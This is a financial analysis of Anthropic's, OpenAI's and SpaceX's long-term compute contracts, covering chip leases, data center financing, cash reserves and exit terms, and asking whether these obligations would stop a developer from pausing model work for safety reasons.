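The bills arrive unevenly. If EconoTimes' figure for the period to the end of 2030 includes the first year, they fall due as follows:

| Period | Amount due | Average per month |
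|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $2.5 billion |

Anthropic's commitments extend far into the future partly because of electricity. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of its power and data center contracts run for 20 years, at prices that rise every year. Anthropic must also pay uncapped fuel costs for some gas-fired plants, and it has guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchases. Its equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for only five years, so it could still be paying for the power three generations of chips later.

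### Revenue, research spending and cash

Anthropic's first-half revenue was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. About 80 percent came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, roughly 15 percent of what it must pay suppliers in the 12 months from October. It has tried to close the gap by offering discounts to customers who commit to several years of minimum spending.

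Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. It also expects its growth rate to fall. The statement is good evidence that managers knew they needed growth to pay the bills, but weak evidence of how they think about any particular model, because a prospectus has to warn investors about everything that might go wrong.

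Research took most of the compute, though the exact amount is uncertain. For the first half, Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and compute and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion. The research figure cannot be right as described, because Global Data Center Hub gives $8.9 billion for all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, and Zinner's figure of 55 percent of revenue comes to the same amount. Perhaps the $9.7 billion includes researchers' pay. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from $8.9 billion leaves about $6.5 billion for training and research, nearly three-quarters of the total.

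This split affects how easily Anthropic could cover its compute bills during a pause. Its $2.4 billion of serving costs supported $16.3 billion of revenue, so a research chip moved to serving would cover its rent if it earned about 15 cents for every dollar an existing serving chip earns. The break-even point in the worked example was 39 cents. Anthropic's threshold is low, though customers might not buy that much more at current prices.

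In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, but its compute and infrastructure costs rose 77 percent, to $9.9 billion. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic, as quoted by Rijo, attributed the loss to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than the same compute under long contracts.

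About half of the quarter's compute bill therefore came from the flexible contracts that the critics propose as the alternative. Anthropic has not published how their prices compare with those of long-term contracts. If short contracts cost two to four times as much as five-year ones, as in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison, the same compute would have cost between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion on long terms. Anthropic would then have paid at least $2.5 billion extra for flexibility in three months, more than enough to explain the operating loss.

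Anthropic can absorb such losses because it has spent little of the money investors gave it. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, despite an accounting loss of about $80 billion that came almost entirely from revaluing notes as the share price rose. Sean notes that Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit. The company sold shares to the public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company itself was selling about 97 percent of the shares on offer, so it should have received roughly $79 billion before fees.

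### The $34.5 billion chip lease

Anthropic did not need this cash to get its chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces Anthropic's largest chip deal, which is for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, Google-designed AI chips.

1. Anthropic commits to lease the TPU racks for five years.
2. A special purpose vehicle, AI XPV Platform, borrows $34.5 billion against that commitment. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, with Blackstone and several global banks.
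3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so that the debt never runs far ahead of the equipment.
4. The vehicle buys the racks, owns them and leases them to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

The debt has three parts, known as tranches, which differ in who gets paid first:

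| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom stand behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | No |

The A investors have first claim on the vehicle's assets. Broadcom, which profits from supplying the racks, also gives them a backstop. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers the A investors' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion. The B investors bear Anthropic's credit risk more or less directly. They charged 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors because they lack the backstop and are repaid later, so Epoch AI treats the gap as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth.

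If the rent repays the whole debt over five years at about 6 percent interest, Anthropic owes around $670 million a month for these racks, or 12 percent of its third-quarter revenue, and would still owe all of it during a pause.

### The buildings

A similar arrangement provides the data centers that house the racks. Epoch AI counts five such projects, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment and $15.2 billion of debt. At each one, a developer contributes the land, permits and grid connection. A project company borrows the money to build and leases the finished space to Fluidstack, a data center operator, which subleases it to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

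At Lake Mariner, the example Epoch AI describes in most detail, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack then rents them for ten years, with options for two five-year extensions. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. The lenders still charge 7.75 percent on $3.2 billion, perhaps because Google's promise takes effect only when each lease begins, and construction could run late.

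Lenders committed most of this money in early 2026. Anthropic had announced its $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The plan fits the critics' picture of a developer that bets on fast growth. Epoch AI instead concludes from the same facts that a shortage of finance is unlikely to hold back frontier compute in the near term.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

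A pause by itself would trigger none of these protections. Anthropic could stop training, or even stop serving customers, and keep paying rent out of its reserves. The guarantors would have reason to worry only if the pause lasted long enough to put the rent payments at risk.

For the chip lease, the simplest case is a default after the vehicle has borrowed all $34.5 billion and repaid nothing. Leaving interest aside, the losses depend on what the racks fetch:

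| The racks sell for | B investors lose | Broadcom pays | A investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $15 billion | $4.5 billion | $15 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

The B investors would take losses first, but Broadcom has the most at stake. In a shortage, Broadcom would probably prefer to take over the lease and keep the racks running for another user, in which case it might lose very little.

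The loss on the buildings falls first on Fluidstack, which owes rent to the project companies, then on Google up to the limits of its promises, and then on the lenders and developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also lose payments they had expected for capacity they had built or reserved. Amazon has some protection on its $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic. Zinner reports that when those loans fall due, Amazon can deduct them from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

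Anthropic's shareholders, including Google and Amazon, would lose the most from a default. Google also has a $121.3 billion contract to supply Anthropic, guarantees the data center leases and is a source of further finance. A default would therefore hurt it in several ways, which gives it a reason to defer payments rather than force one. But Google is also a competitor with the right to take over at least some of the leases, so if Anthropic paused until it ran out of money, its computing power might go to a rival.

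### The Nscale contract

Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only if suppliers deliver, which they may fail to do. Nscale, an AI cloud company, agreed in August to provide 460 megawatts for six years at the Monarch Compute Campus. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, valued the deal at $45 billion. That is about $16 million per megawatt per year, within the usual range for long contracts.

According to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026), Nscale disclosed in September that it could receive up to $44.6 billion under four contracts. The payments depend on delivery and on keeping the service available, and under one contract Anthropic must first accept the capacity. Anthropic may end the deal if delivery is late. Late delivery is a real possibility, since Nscale lost $1.02 billion in six months and had no committed financing for the Anthropic project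 in mid-November (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*).

This clause is of limited help to a company that wants to wait. Anthropic can leave if Nscale fails to deliver, whatever its reasons, but not if Nscale delivers on time and a safety test goes badly. The same is true of the Microsoft contract and of the breach clauses with Google and Amazon. Among the large contracts with published exit terms, only the SpaceXAI deals would let Anthropic leave on its own initiative, with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

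### Buying too much and buying too little

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company must arrange its compute years before it knows what revenue that compute will bring, according to EconoTimes. The company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and cannot pay if it buys too much. Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. In an interview for a magazine profile that month, Amodei said, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center," which Fortune (2026) later reprinted.

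A company that plans for the 10th percentile of demand will be short of compute about nine times in ten, and Anthropic was short in 2026. It told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. It limited how much customers could use its models, then bought the expensive short-term capacity that turned the third quarter into a loss. It could not fix the shortage any other way because it orders compute 12 to 18 months before delivery.

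Anthropic's commitments have grown fast, but it seems to have kept them in roughly constant proportion to its sales. At the end of 2025 its minimum purchases and unstarted leases came to at most $105 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the pace of the time. The November total of $900 billion is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. This approach looks prudent while sales are growing, but it leaves Anthropic badly exposed if that growth stops.

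Anthropic has deliberately kept one kind of flexibility. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in buildings that partners run for it. Global Data Center Hub quotes the aim as securing data center space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Buildings and power cost much less than the chips, so a company that has promised only to rent a building can still decide not to fill it. Anthropic has already given up some of this flexibility by signing the $125.2 billion of chip leases.

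### How long Anthropic could wait

By the cash test from the worked example, the $131.9 billion Anthropic held at the end of September would last roughly 17 months with no revenue, or about 27 months with the money from the share sale. The take-or-pay customer in the example could last five months. These estimates are based on the roughly $5.9 billion a month Anthropic owes suppliers in the year from October 2026 and its other costs, which ran at about $1.9 billion a month in the third quarter, leaving out compute and the donation charge.

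A complete stop is an extreme case. Suppose instead that Anthropic held back new models and its revenue merely stayed at the third-quarter level of about $5.7 billion a month:

- Until September 2027 it would lose about $2 billion a month.
- From October 2027 its bills would rise, and the shortfall would grow to about $6 billion a month.
- With the share sale money, its reserves would run out in the spring of 2030. Without it, they would have run out about a year earlier.

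The Google chips due from 2028 would bring the date forward by about nine months. Prices for AI services are also falling, so it would be hard to keep revenue level with aging models. Even so, waiting three or six months would use up only a small part of what Anthropic has, so the fixed bills alone cannot explain a refusal to wait that long.

The pressure becomes much stronger toward the end of the decade. To cover its commitments and other costs from October 2027, Anthropic needs about twice its third-quarter revenue. Revenue grew twelvefold in the year to that quarter, so it may double easily if customer demand keeps growing. The pressure depends largely on how much that growth relies on new models. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and some might have kept increasing their use of an older model while supply was short. But they can also switch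 to a rival's better model at short notice.

Part of the reserve would shrink during a long pause, when Anthropic would need it. Google has offered up to a further $20 billion, but the money depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets for the previous 12 months, and Google can delay it if Anthropic misses them. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom's financing line, which Forlini puts at up to $42 billion, is for rent on its equipment and could help more, but Anthropic would still have to repay whatever it borrowed to rent idle racks.

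Anthropic may have reason to delay training or deploying a model sooner than its lenders expected. In the November 2 amendment, it told investors that its models might "imminently" meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up progress, and reaching it brings extra safety requirements. If that happens in late 2026 or 2027, it will fall in the period when a delay would cost the company least. Anthropic limited some of its strongest models to selected customers in 2026, when it had already made these compute commitments.

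Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects alongside those of shareholders, and they could defend a costly delay on those grounds. Broadcom, Google and the bondholders have no such duty, and Anthropic would still owe rent during a delay.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide pause, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI. Both reasons concern competitors and would apply equally to a company that owed its suppliers nothing.

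## OpenAI and Oracle: large commitments revised under financial strain

Anthropic's prospectus discloses what it owes, but OpenAI has not published one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed for a share sale on June 8, but the filing was confidential and no public version had appeared by early December. The best evidence of OpenAI's obligations comes from announcements, its suppliers' filings, and press reports about its accounts.

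OpenAI sharply lowered its spending plans within a few months. This matters for the critics' argument because a commitment that a developer can shrink at will puts little pressure on it to keep training and selling models.

### Four totals for the same company

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By early 2026 OpenAI had a new target of about $600 billion, and BTW Media's *OpenAI IPO turns compute procurement into a market test* gives 2030 as its end date. Altman's eight years run past 2030, so the two figures cover different periods. If OpenAI had planned to spend the $1.4 trillion evenly, about $875 billion would have fallen between 2026 and 2030, which makes the cut closer to a third. The cut is smaller if OpenAI had planned to spend more in the later years. Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers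 Is Running Into Trouble* treats the $1.4 trillion as a total for this decade and describes a cut of more than half.

The investor Tunguz added up the announced deals and reached $1.15 trillion, though he had to guess at the yearly payments because the contracts work differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* puts purchase commitments at about $665 billion, based on financial statements that The Information reviewed.

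| Total | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Altman's figure for all commitments | Eight years from late 2025 |
| $1.15 trillion | Tunguz's estimate from announced deals | 2025 to 2035 |
| $665 billion | Purchase commitments at March 31, 2026 | Not public |
| $600 billion | Planned spending | To 2030 |

The $665 billion is the most reliable of these figures because it comes from OpenAI's own accounts. It is $485 billion below Tunguz's total, and the chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom probably explain most of the gap. For example, OpenAI's deal with AMD is for six gigawatts of chips, and OpenAI may not yet have placed binding orders for most of them.

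OpenAI has almost no sunk costs in the strict sense. At the end of March it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. It spent $46 million on property and equipment in the first quarter, enough for slightly less than one megawatt of capacity at Huang's price. Its commitments, however, are very large for its size. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) put its revenue at roughly $2 billion a month in the spring, so its $665 billion of commitments equaled about 28 years of revenue. Anthropic's commitments equaled about 13 years of its revenue in November. Part of the difference comes from accounting, since Sacra notes that OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through cloud partners while Anthropic counts the full amount.

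OpenAI's total commitments have probably risen since March. SB Energy, a data center developer that SoftBank controls and OpenAI backs, had $430 billion of contracted future revenue by October. Parekh, summarizing the Financial Times, writes that most of it would come from OpenAI, which means at least $215 billion. PitchBook did not list SB Energy among OpenAI's suppliers in the spring, although some of the money may overlap with commitments to Stargate, the building program OpenAI and partners announced in January 2025.

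### Which deals survived

| Deal | Size when announced | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle cloud contract | $300 billion over five years | In force, and Oracle says it has the money to deliver |
| Expansion of Oracle's Abilene campus | Extra capacity at the site in Texas | Dropped |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | Reduced to $30 billion |
| Amazon, CoreWeave and AMD | $38 billion, $22.4 billion and six gigawatts | Still among OpenAI's reported commitments after it filed to go public |
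| Cerebras chips | More than $20 billion over three years | Firm for 750 megawatts, with an option on 1,250 more |
| SB Energy sites | Most of $430 billion | None complete by October |

The Abilene expansion is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up planned capacity. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had abandoned it. The original campus went ahead. In a November 20 statement, Oracle said the campus was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained its flagship model, Astra-6, there, but did not mention the expansion.

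Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's chips. It invested $30 billion instead, and Jensen Huang said this "might be the last" investment before OpenAI went public. The change made OpenAI's position harder, because it lost a possible $70 billion and nothing suggests that its cloud contracts shrank to match.

So far, OpenAI has mostly revised plans that were not yet under contract. No supplier has announced a reduction in a signed contract.

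### Why a signed contract can bind less than it seems

More than 60 percent of the two gigawatts in OpenAI's deal with Cerebras is optional. Claw Times, a small site summarizing the chipmaker's own prospectus, reports that Cerebras will supply 250 megawatts a year from 2026 through 2028, and that OpenAI can then buy another 1.25 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI is still under some pressure to buy the optional capacity, because Cerebras also gave it warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares, and OpenAI receives all of them only if it buys enough.

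Other payments depend on delivery, and many data centers are late. Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large American projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and an estimate from Bernstein that only about 35 percent of the planned pipeline is credible. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports that construction had not started on half of the large projects announced for the year. OpenAI may therefore receive some of its capacity years late, or never, without asking for a delay. But Bryant notes that some contracts stop tenants from leaving when a project is late.

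Oracle had a backlog of about $638 billion in signed contracts in mid-2026. The Standard's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* reports that Oracle expects 12 percent of this revenue within a year and another 34 percent in the two years after that. The remaining 54 percent, about $345 billion, is more than three years away, which leaves time to renegotiate.

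OpenAI's strongest protection may be that Oracle depends on it. Oracle's backlog jumped to $455 billion in 2025, mostly because of a single five-year, $300 billion contract, according to CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*. Bank of America's analysts later estimated that OpenAI accounts for more than half of the backlog, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, although Oracle has not confirmed this. Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up* explains that accounting rules let Oracle disclose a contract's size without naming the customer, so Oracle's lenders also have to rely on such estimates.

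PitchBook puts the Oracle contract at $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI expected to earn that year. It concludes that the commitments "do not flex downward" while revenue does, which is true of the contracts as written. But Oracle would gain little by suing a customer that owns almost no equipment, and it is counting on the money, since $60 billion is more than a quarter of the revenue of at least $225 billion it wants in its 2030 fiscal year. Accepting lower or later payments might well be its best option.

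Microsoft has already made a concession of this kind. In October 2025 it agreed to sell OpenAI $250 billion of cloud services. According to Sacra, it accepted in a later renegotiation that its share of OpenAI's revenue would be capped and that those payments would end after 2030.

Oracle's alternative is to find other customers. Its managers say they can move AI capacity from one customer to another within hours, according to *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. That would strengthen Oracle in a shortage, but the article also cites a Goldman Sachs warning that data center occupancy will peak in late 2026.

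None of this would help much with a voluntary pause. A supplier makes concessions to a customer that cannot pay because refusing would leave the supplier worse off. It has no such reason to help a customer that can pay but would rather wait. To get the same treatment, OpenAI would have to claim financial distress, which would frighten its investors.

In November 2026, OpenAI also made some projects more expensive to cancel. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that the company promised "financial assurances" to protect other electricity users if its projects are late or never open. The promise came two days after Democrats won Congress while campaigning for curbs on data centers. It is fair to those electricity users, but it means OpenAI would still have to pay part of the cost of a planned site after dropping the project.

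### Oracle's borrowing

OpenAI's accounts show little infrastructure spending because much of that spending appears in Oracle's. Oracle, a database company that has become a seller of computing power, spent $55.7 billion on data centers in the year to May 2026. Its average quarterly spending was about 300 times what OpenAI spent on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. To help pay for the data centers, Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of new share capital. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus $23.7 billion.

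Investors disliked each increase in the bill and welcomed signs of restraint:

| Date in 2026 | What Oracle announced | What its shares did |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | A plan to raise $50 billion for AI infrastructure | Opened higher and closed lower |
| June | Up to $95 billion of capital spending and about $40 billion of new funding in the next fiscal year | Fell 8.9 percent after hours |
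| October 28 | A $20 billion limit on new funding through May 2030 | Rose as much as 14 percent |
| November 20 | All the money for the OpenAI contract is in place | Rose as much as 3.3 percent after hours |

*Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’* (Roytburg, 2026) links the February fall to Oracle reminding investors that the infrastructure was for OpenAI. The June figures come from *Oracle forecasts $95 bn in capex for FY27* (Outlook Business). In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk. Many funds are not allowed to hold junk-rated bonds. By late October Oracle's shares had lost a third of their value since January, according to *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026).

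EconoTimes' *Wall Street Weighs AI Spending as Major Indexes Finish Mixed* (2026) reports that Oracle's October limit covers new money from capital markets until May 2030, half in shares and half in debt, and excludes refinancing. Oracle raised the full $20 billion within about three weeks, so if construction costs more than planned or OpenAI pays late, Oracle will have to find the money elsewhere or break its promise.

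Oracle also gets financing from suppliers and customers. It suggested in late 2025 that vendor financing could cut its costs, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch Amid Underwhelming Oracle Quarter, Massive AI Buildout*, and by November 2026 it described such financing as in place. Paying chip suppliers later eases Oracle's cash position, but Oracle still owes the money. Customers have also prepaid for chips, or supplied their own, in contracts worth $75 billion for the hardware alone. These customers, whom Oracle does not name, have sunk costs even though Oracle runs the buildings. OpenAI's small capital spending suggests that it is not buying many chips outright, though it could have prepaid for some.

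Oracle's November 20 statement is good evidence that Oracle could pay for construction, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could pay Oracle. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) describes how Oracle posted the statement one minute after the stock market closed and dismissed any contrary reports in advance. Oracle's forecast of more than $30 billion in free cash flow for the year to May 2029 also depends on the revenue arriving. Oracle expects to run more than ten gigawatts of capacity by mid-2028, and if its largest customer stopped paying then, Oracle would already have done most of the spending.

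Investors were pressing Oracle to build less, at least until the funding was secured. Financial pressure can slow the construction of capacity that has not yet been built, although critics of sunk spending tend to assume that it makes companies move faster.

### Rent on a building without power

Project Jupiter, in New Mexico, shows who pays when a site runs late. Oracle has agreed to rent the site, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl is developing it, and lenders have provided $18 billion in loans. Under the plan, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the project, and the project repays its lenders.

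In September 2026 Oracle sent the Blue Owl unit a force majeure notice, citing delays in securing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). A force majeure clause excuses one side of a contract from certain duties when events outside its control interfere. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle wanted protection from having to pay rent if the planned 2028 opening is delayed, and denied it was leaving the project.

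Even if the notice lets Oracle defer rent, Oracle still appears to owe some payments to the project's financiers, according to Bryant, who also mentions problems with permits for a natural gas pipeline. A cloud customer normally starts paying when the chips work, so OpenAI probably owes nothing for the site in the meantime. Oracle would then bear the cost of the delay without income from OpenAI for the site.

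A late pipeline can excuse a tenant from its obligations, as with the late-delivery clause in Anthropic's Nscale contract, but OpenAI would not be excused if it decided in 2028 to put off training its next model.

### The cost of credit in autumn 2026

By the time Oracle sent its notice, lenders had become much more cautious. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 and $23 billion in September, a fall of about 80 percent. Monthly totals swing with a few large deals, so the prices lenders asked are more informative than the size of the drop. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, also found growing fear among lenders in mid-October.

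CoreWeave had the most visible trouble. Its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week, and the yield on one of its unsecured bonds passed 15 percent. Bond prices implied a more than 60 percent chance that it would miss its obligations. CoreWeave's chief executive called the moves irrational, and the shares recovered somewhat after Huang defended the company.

Investors worried because CoreWeave leases its buildings for 15 years or more but rents the computing to customers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for much shorter periods. It had $72 billion of liabilities for 51 data centers. A take-or-pay contract protects CoreWeave for about five years, after which it needs a renewal or a new customer to cover up to a decade of rent.

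Higher bond yields raise developers' costs slowly. CoreWeave's existing bonds have fixed rates, so it pays the new rate only on new borrowing. Loans secured on chips also have lower rates than unsecured bonds. But the monthly payment on a five-year loan repaid in equal installments is about 23 percent higher at 15 percent interest than at 6 percent. A provider facing that increase must charge more for its next cluster or not build it.

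SB Energy was the more important case for OpenAI. It needed $174 billion to build what it had promised, had not finished any data centers, and had put its own share sale on hold. If SB Energy cannot raise the money, much of OpenAI's largest recent commitment may never fall due, leaving OpenAI with smaller bills and less compute.

The companies in this market also depend on one another for money. OpenAI is a customer of CoreWeave and both a customer and a backer of SB Energy. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and SB Energy and has promised to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Trouble at one of these companies would weaken the others, so a long pause at OpenAI would worry many lenders besides its own.

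### Launches, advertising and testing

OpenAI needed money. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Sacra cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it generated from 2026 through 2030, or about $4.6 billion a month. Anthropic, by contrast, generated cash from its operations in the first half of 2026.

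The evidence that this need changed OpenAI's decisions about models is weaker, and the best of it concerns what the company chose to work on. In early 2026 executives cut back "side quests" to concentrate on business customers and coding, which Tangermann presents as a search for revenue before a share sale. One analyst he quotes explains OpenAI's new caution about spending in the same way. The timing fits, but the link is their interpretation, and OpenAI could have made the same choice because coding models help with its research. In any case, the change concerned which products OpenAI built, so it is little evidence of how quickly OpenAI released them.

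Shorter safety testing would be more direct evidence of pressure from these commitments. In the best-known report of it, the Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time testers had with new models from months to days, but attributed the cut to pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI signed the $300 billion Oracle contract and most of the others later that year, so they cannot explain why the rush began, though they may have added to it afterward.

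Advertising offers mixed evidence of pressure from these commitments. In December 2025, weeks after giving the $1.4 trillion figure, Altman told staff in a leaked memo to delay work on advertising and improve ChatGPT, because Google's newest model had caught up. OpenAI would probably not have delayed a new source of income if its bills had been setting priorities month by month. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, but the cost of serving free users is enough to explain that decision.

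A short delay to a release would barely change OpenAI's cash forecasts. If waiting three months cost it a tenth of its revenue at the spring rate, it would lose about $0.6 billion, or roughly four days of the average shortfall it already expects. Investors are a more likely source of pressure, because OpenAI has to raise the $278 billion, and a developer that seems to be falling behind will find it harder to raise money.

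OpenAI has delayed its share sale, although PitchBook argued in the spring that going public after Anthropic would leave OpenAI in a weak position. A later PitchBook note, also titled *OpenAI* (2026), describes a long disagreement inside the company. Altman pushed for a sale as early as September 2026, while the chief financial officer wanted to wait until 2027, partly because of the scale of the spending commitments. In that disagreement, the commitments were a reason to wait, since public investors would examine them closely.

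Altman later told employees to expect a public offering "within the next year", and Anthropic went first. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reports his explanation that progress on AI that improves itself might make it better to stay private for a while. The Decoder suspects that Anthropic's growth looked stronger and OpenAI feared a lower valuation. Both could be true. OpenAI put off what might have been its largest single source of cash, which would have been difficult for a company desperate to meet next year's bills.

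## SpaceX: an owner that rents its clusters to rival labs

OpenAI owns almost no equipment, whereas SpaceX has built some of the largest AI clusters in the world. In 2026 SpaceX leased a large share of its chips to two competitors, although the critics would expect a company that owns so many to use them for its own models.

SpaceX acquired the clusters along with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) dates the merger to February 2, 2026. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that xAI built its first cluster, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Aletihad (2026) reports that xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which was short of compute, and in June it signed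 a similar agreement with Google.

### Why Colossus 1 was hard to train on

Constantin, relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that SpaceX ran into network delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. In a training run, each chip works on its own share of the data, then waits while all the chips exchange results, and this cycle repeats many thousands of times. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles through optical fiber, far longer than it takes to cross a building, and the switches along the way add more delay. Colossus 1's own network equipment was also aging.

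The mix of chips made matters worse. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports more than 220,000 of them, including H100s, H200s and the much faster GB200s. If engineers divide a training run evenly among them, the GB200s finish each step early and wait for the H100s. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but must then keep the whole run in balance. SpaceX's newer sites use only Nvidia's Blackwell generation. SpaceX moved its training to one of them, Colossus 2, and was training Grok 5 there in May, according to the prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

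These problems affect serving much less, and The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to run Claude for its subscribers.

Hardware may not be the only reason xAI had spare chips. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on The Information's reporting, reports that xAI's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training, had fewer than five people in mid-May, down from more than twenty a year earlier. Alderson suspects that demand for Grok was far below what xAI had planned for. A company with few researchers and few users would have had spare chips even if its network had worked perfectly.

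SpaceX therefore gave up a cluster it could not use well and kept training on a better one. So the lease is weak evidence that an owner would stop a run it wanted to finish, but better evidence of how much an owner could earn from its chips if it did stop.

### When each side can leave

The terms have changed several times, and published accounts disagree about the exit dates. The table gives Anthropic's June terms and those that replaced them by October, both from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Either side can give notice in every case.

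| Lease | Monthly fee | Runs until | 90 days' notice possible from | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October terms (two agreements) | About $3.1 billion together, from December 2026 | 2029 | January 2027 and March 2027 | Early April and late May 2027 |
| Google | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 | January 2027 | About April 1, 2027 |

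Some reports, including 虎嗅网's, say Anthropic initially committed to six months. That fits the June terms if it means three months in which neither side could give notice, followed by the 90-day notice period. SpaceX's May prospectus had mentioned only the 90 days, and Malik (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, reports that SpaceX added the three-month term in an amendment. Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter", which, taken literally, would be nine months. The October terms superseded all of these versions.

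Google's lease also required SpaceX to deliver about 110,000 Nvidia chips by September 30. If SpaceX was still short a month later, Google could leave or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. Google may have accepted fewer chips, which would explain why reports in November gave two figures for its payments. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), citing The New York Times, gives roughly $800 million a month, which would pay for about 96,000 chips at the contract's rate. But the Times may only have rounded, and a few days later *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) still gave $920 million.

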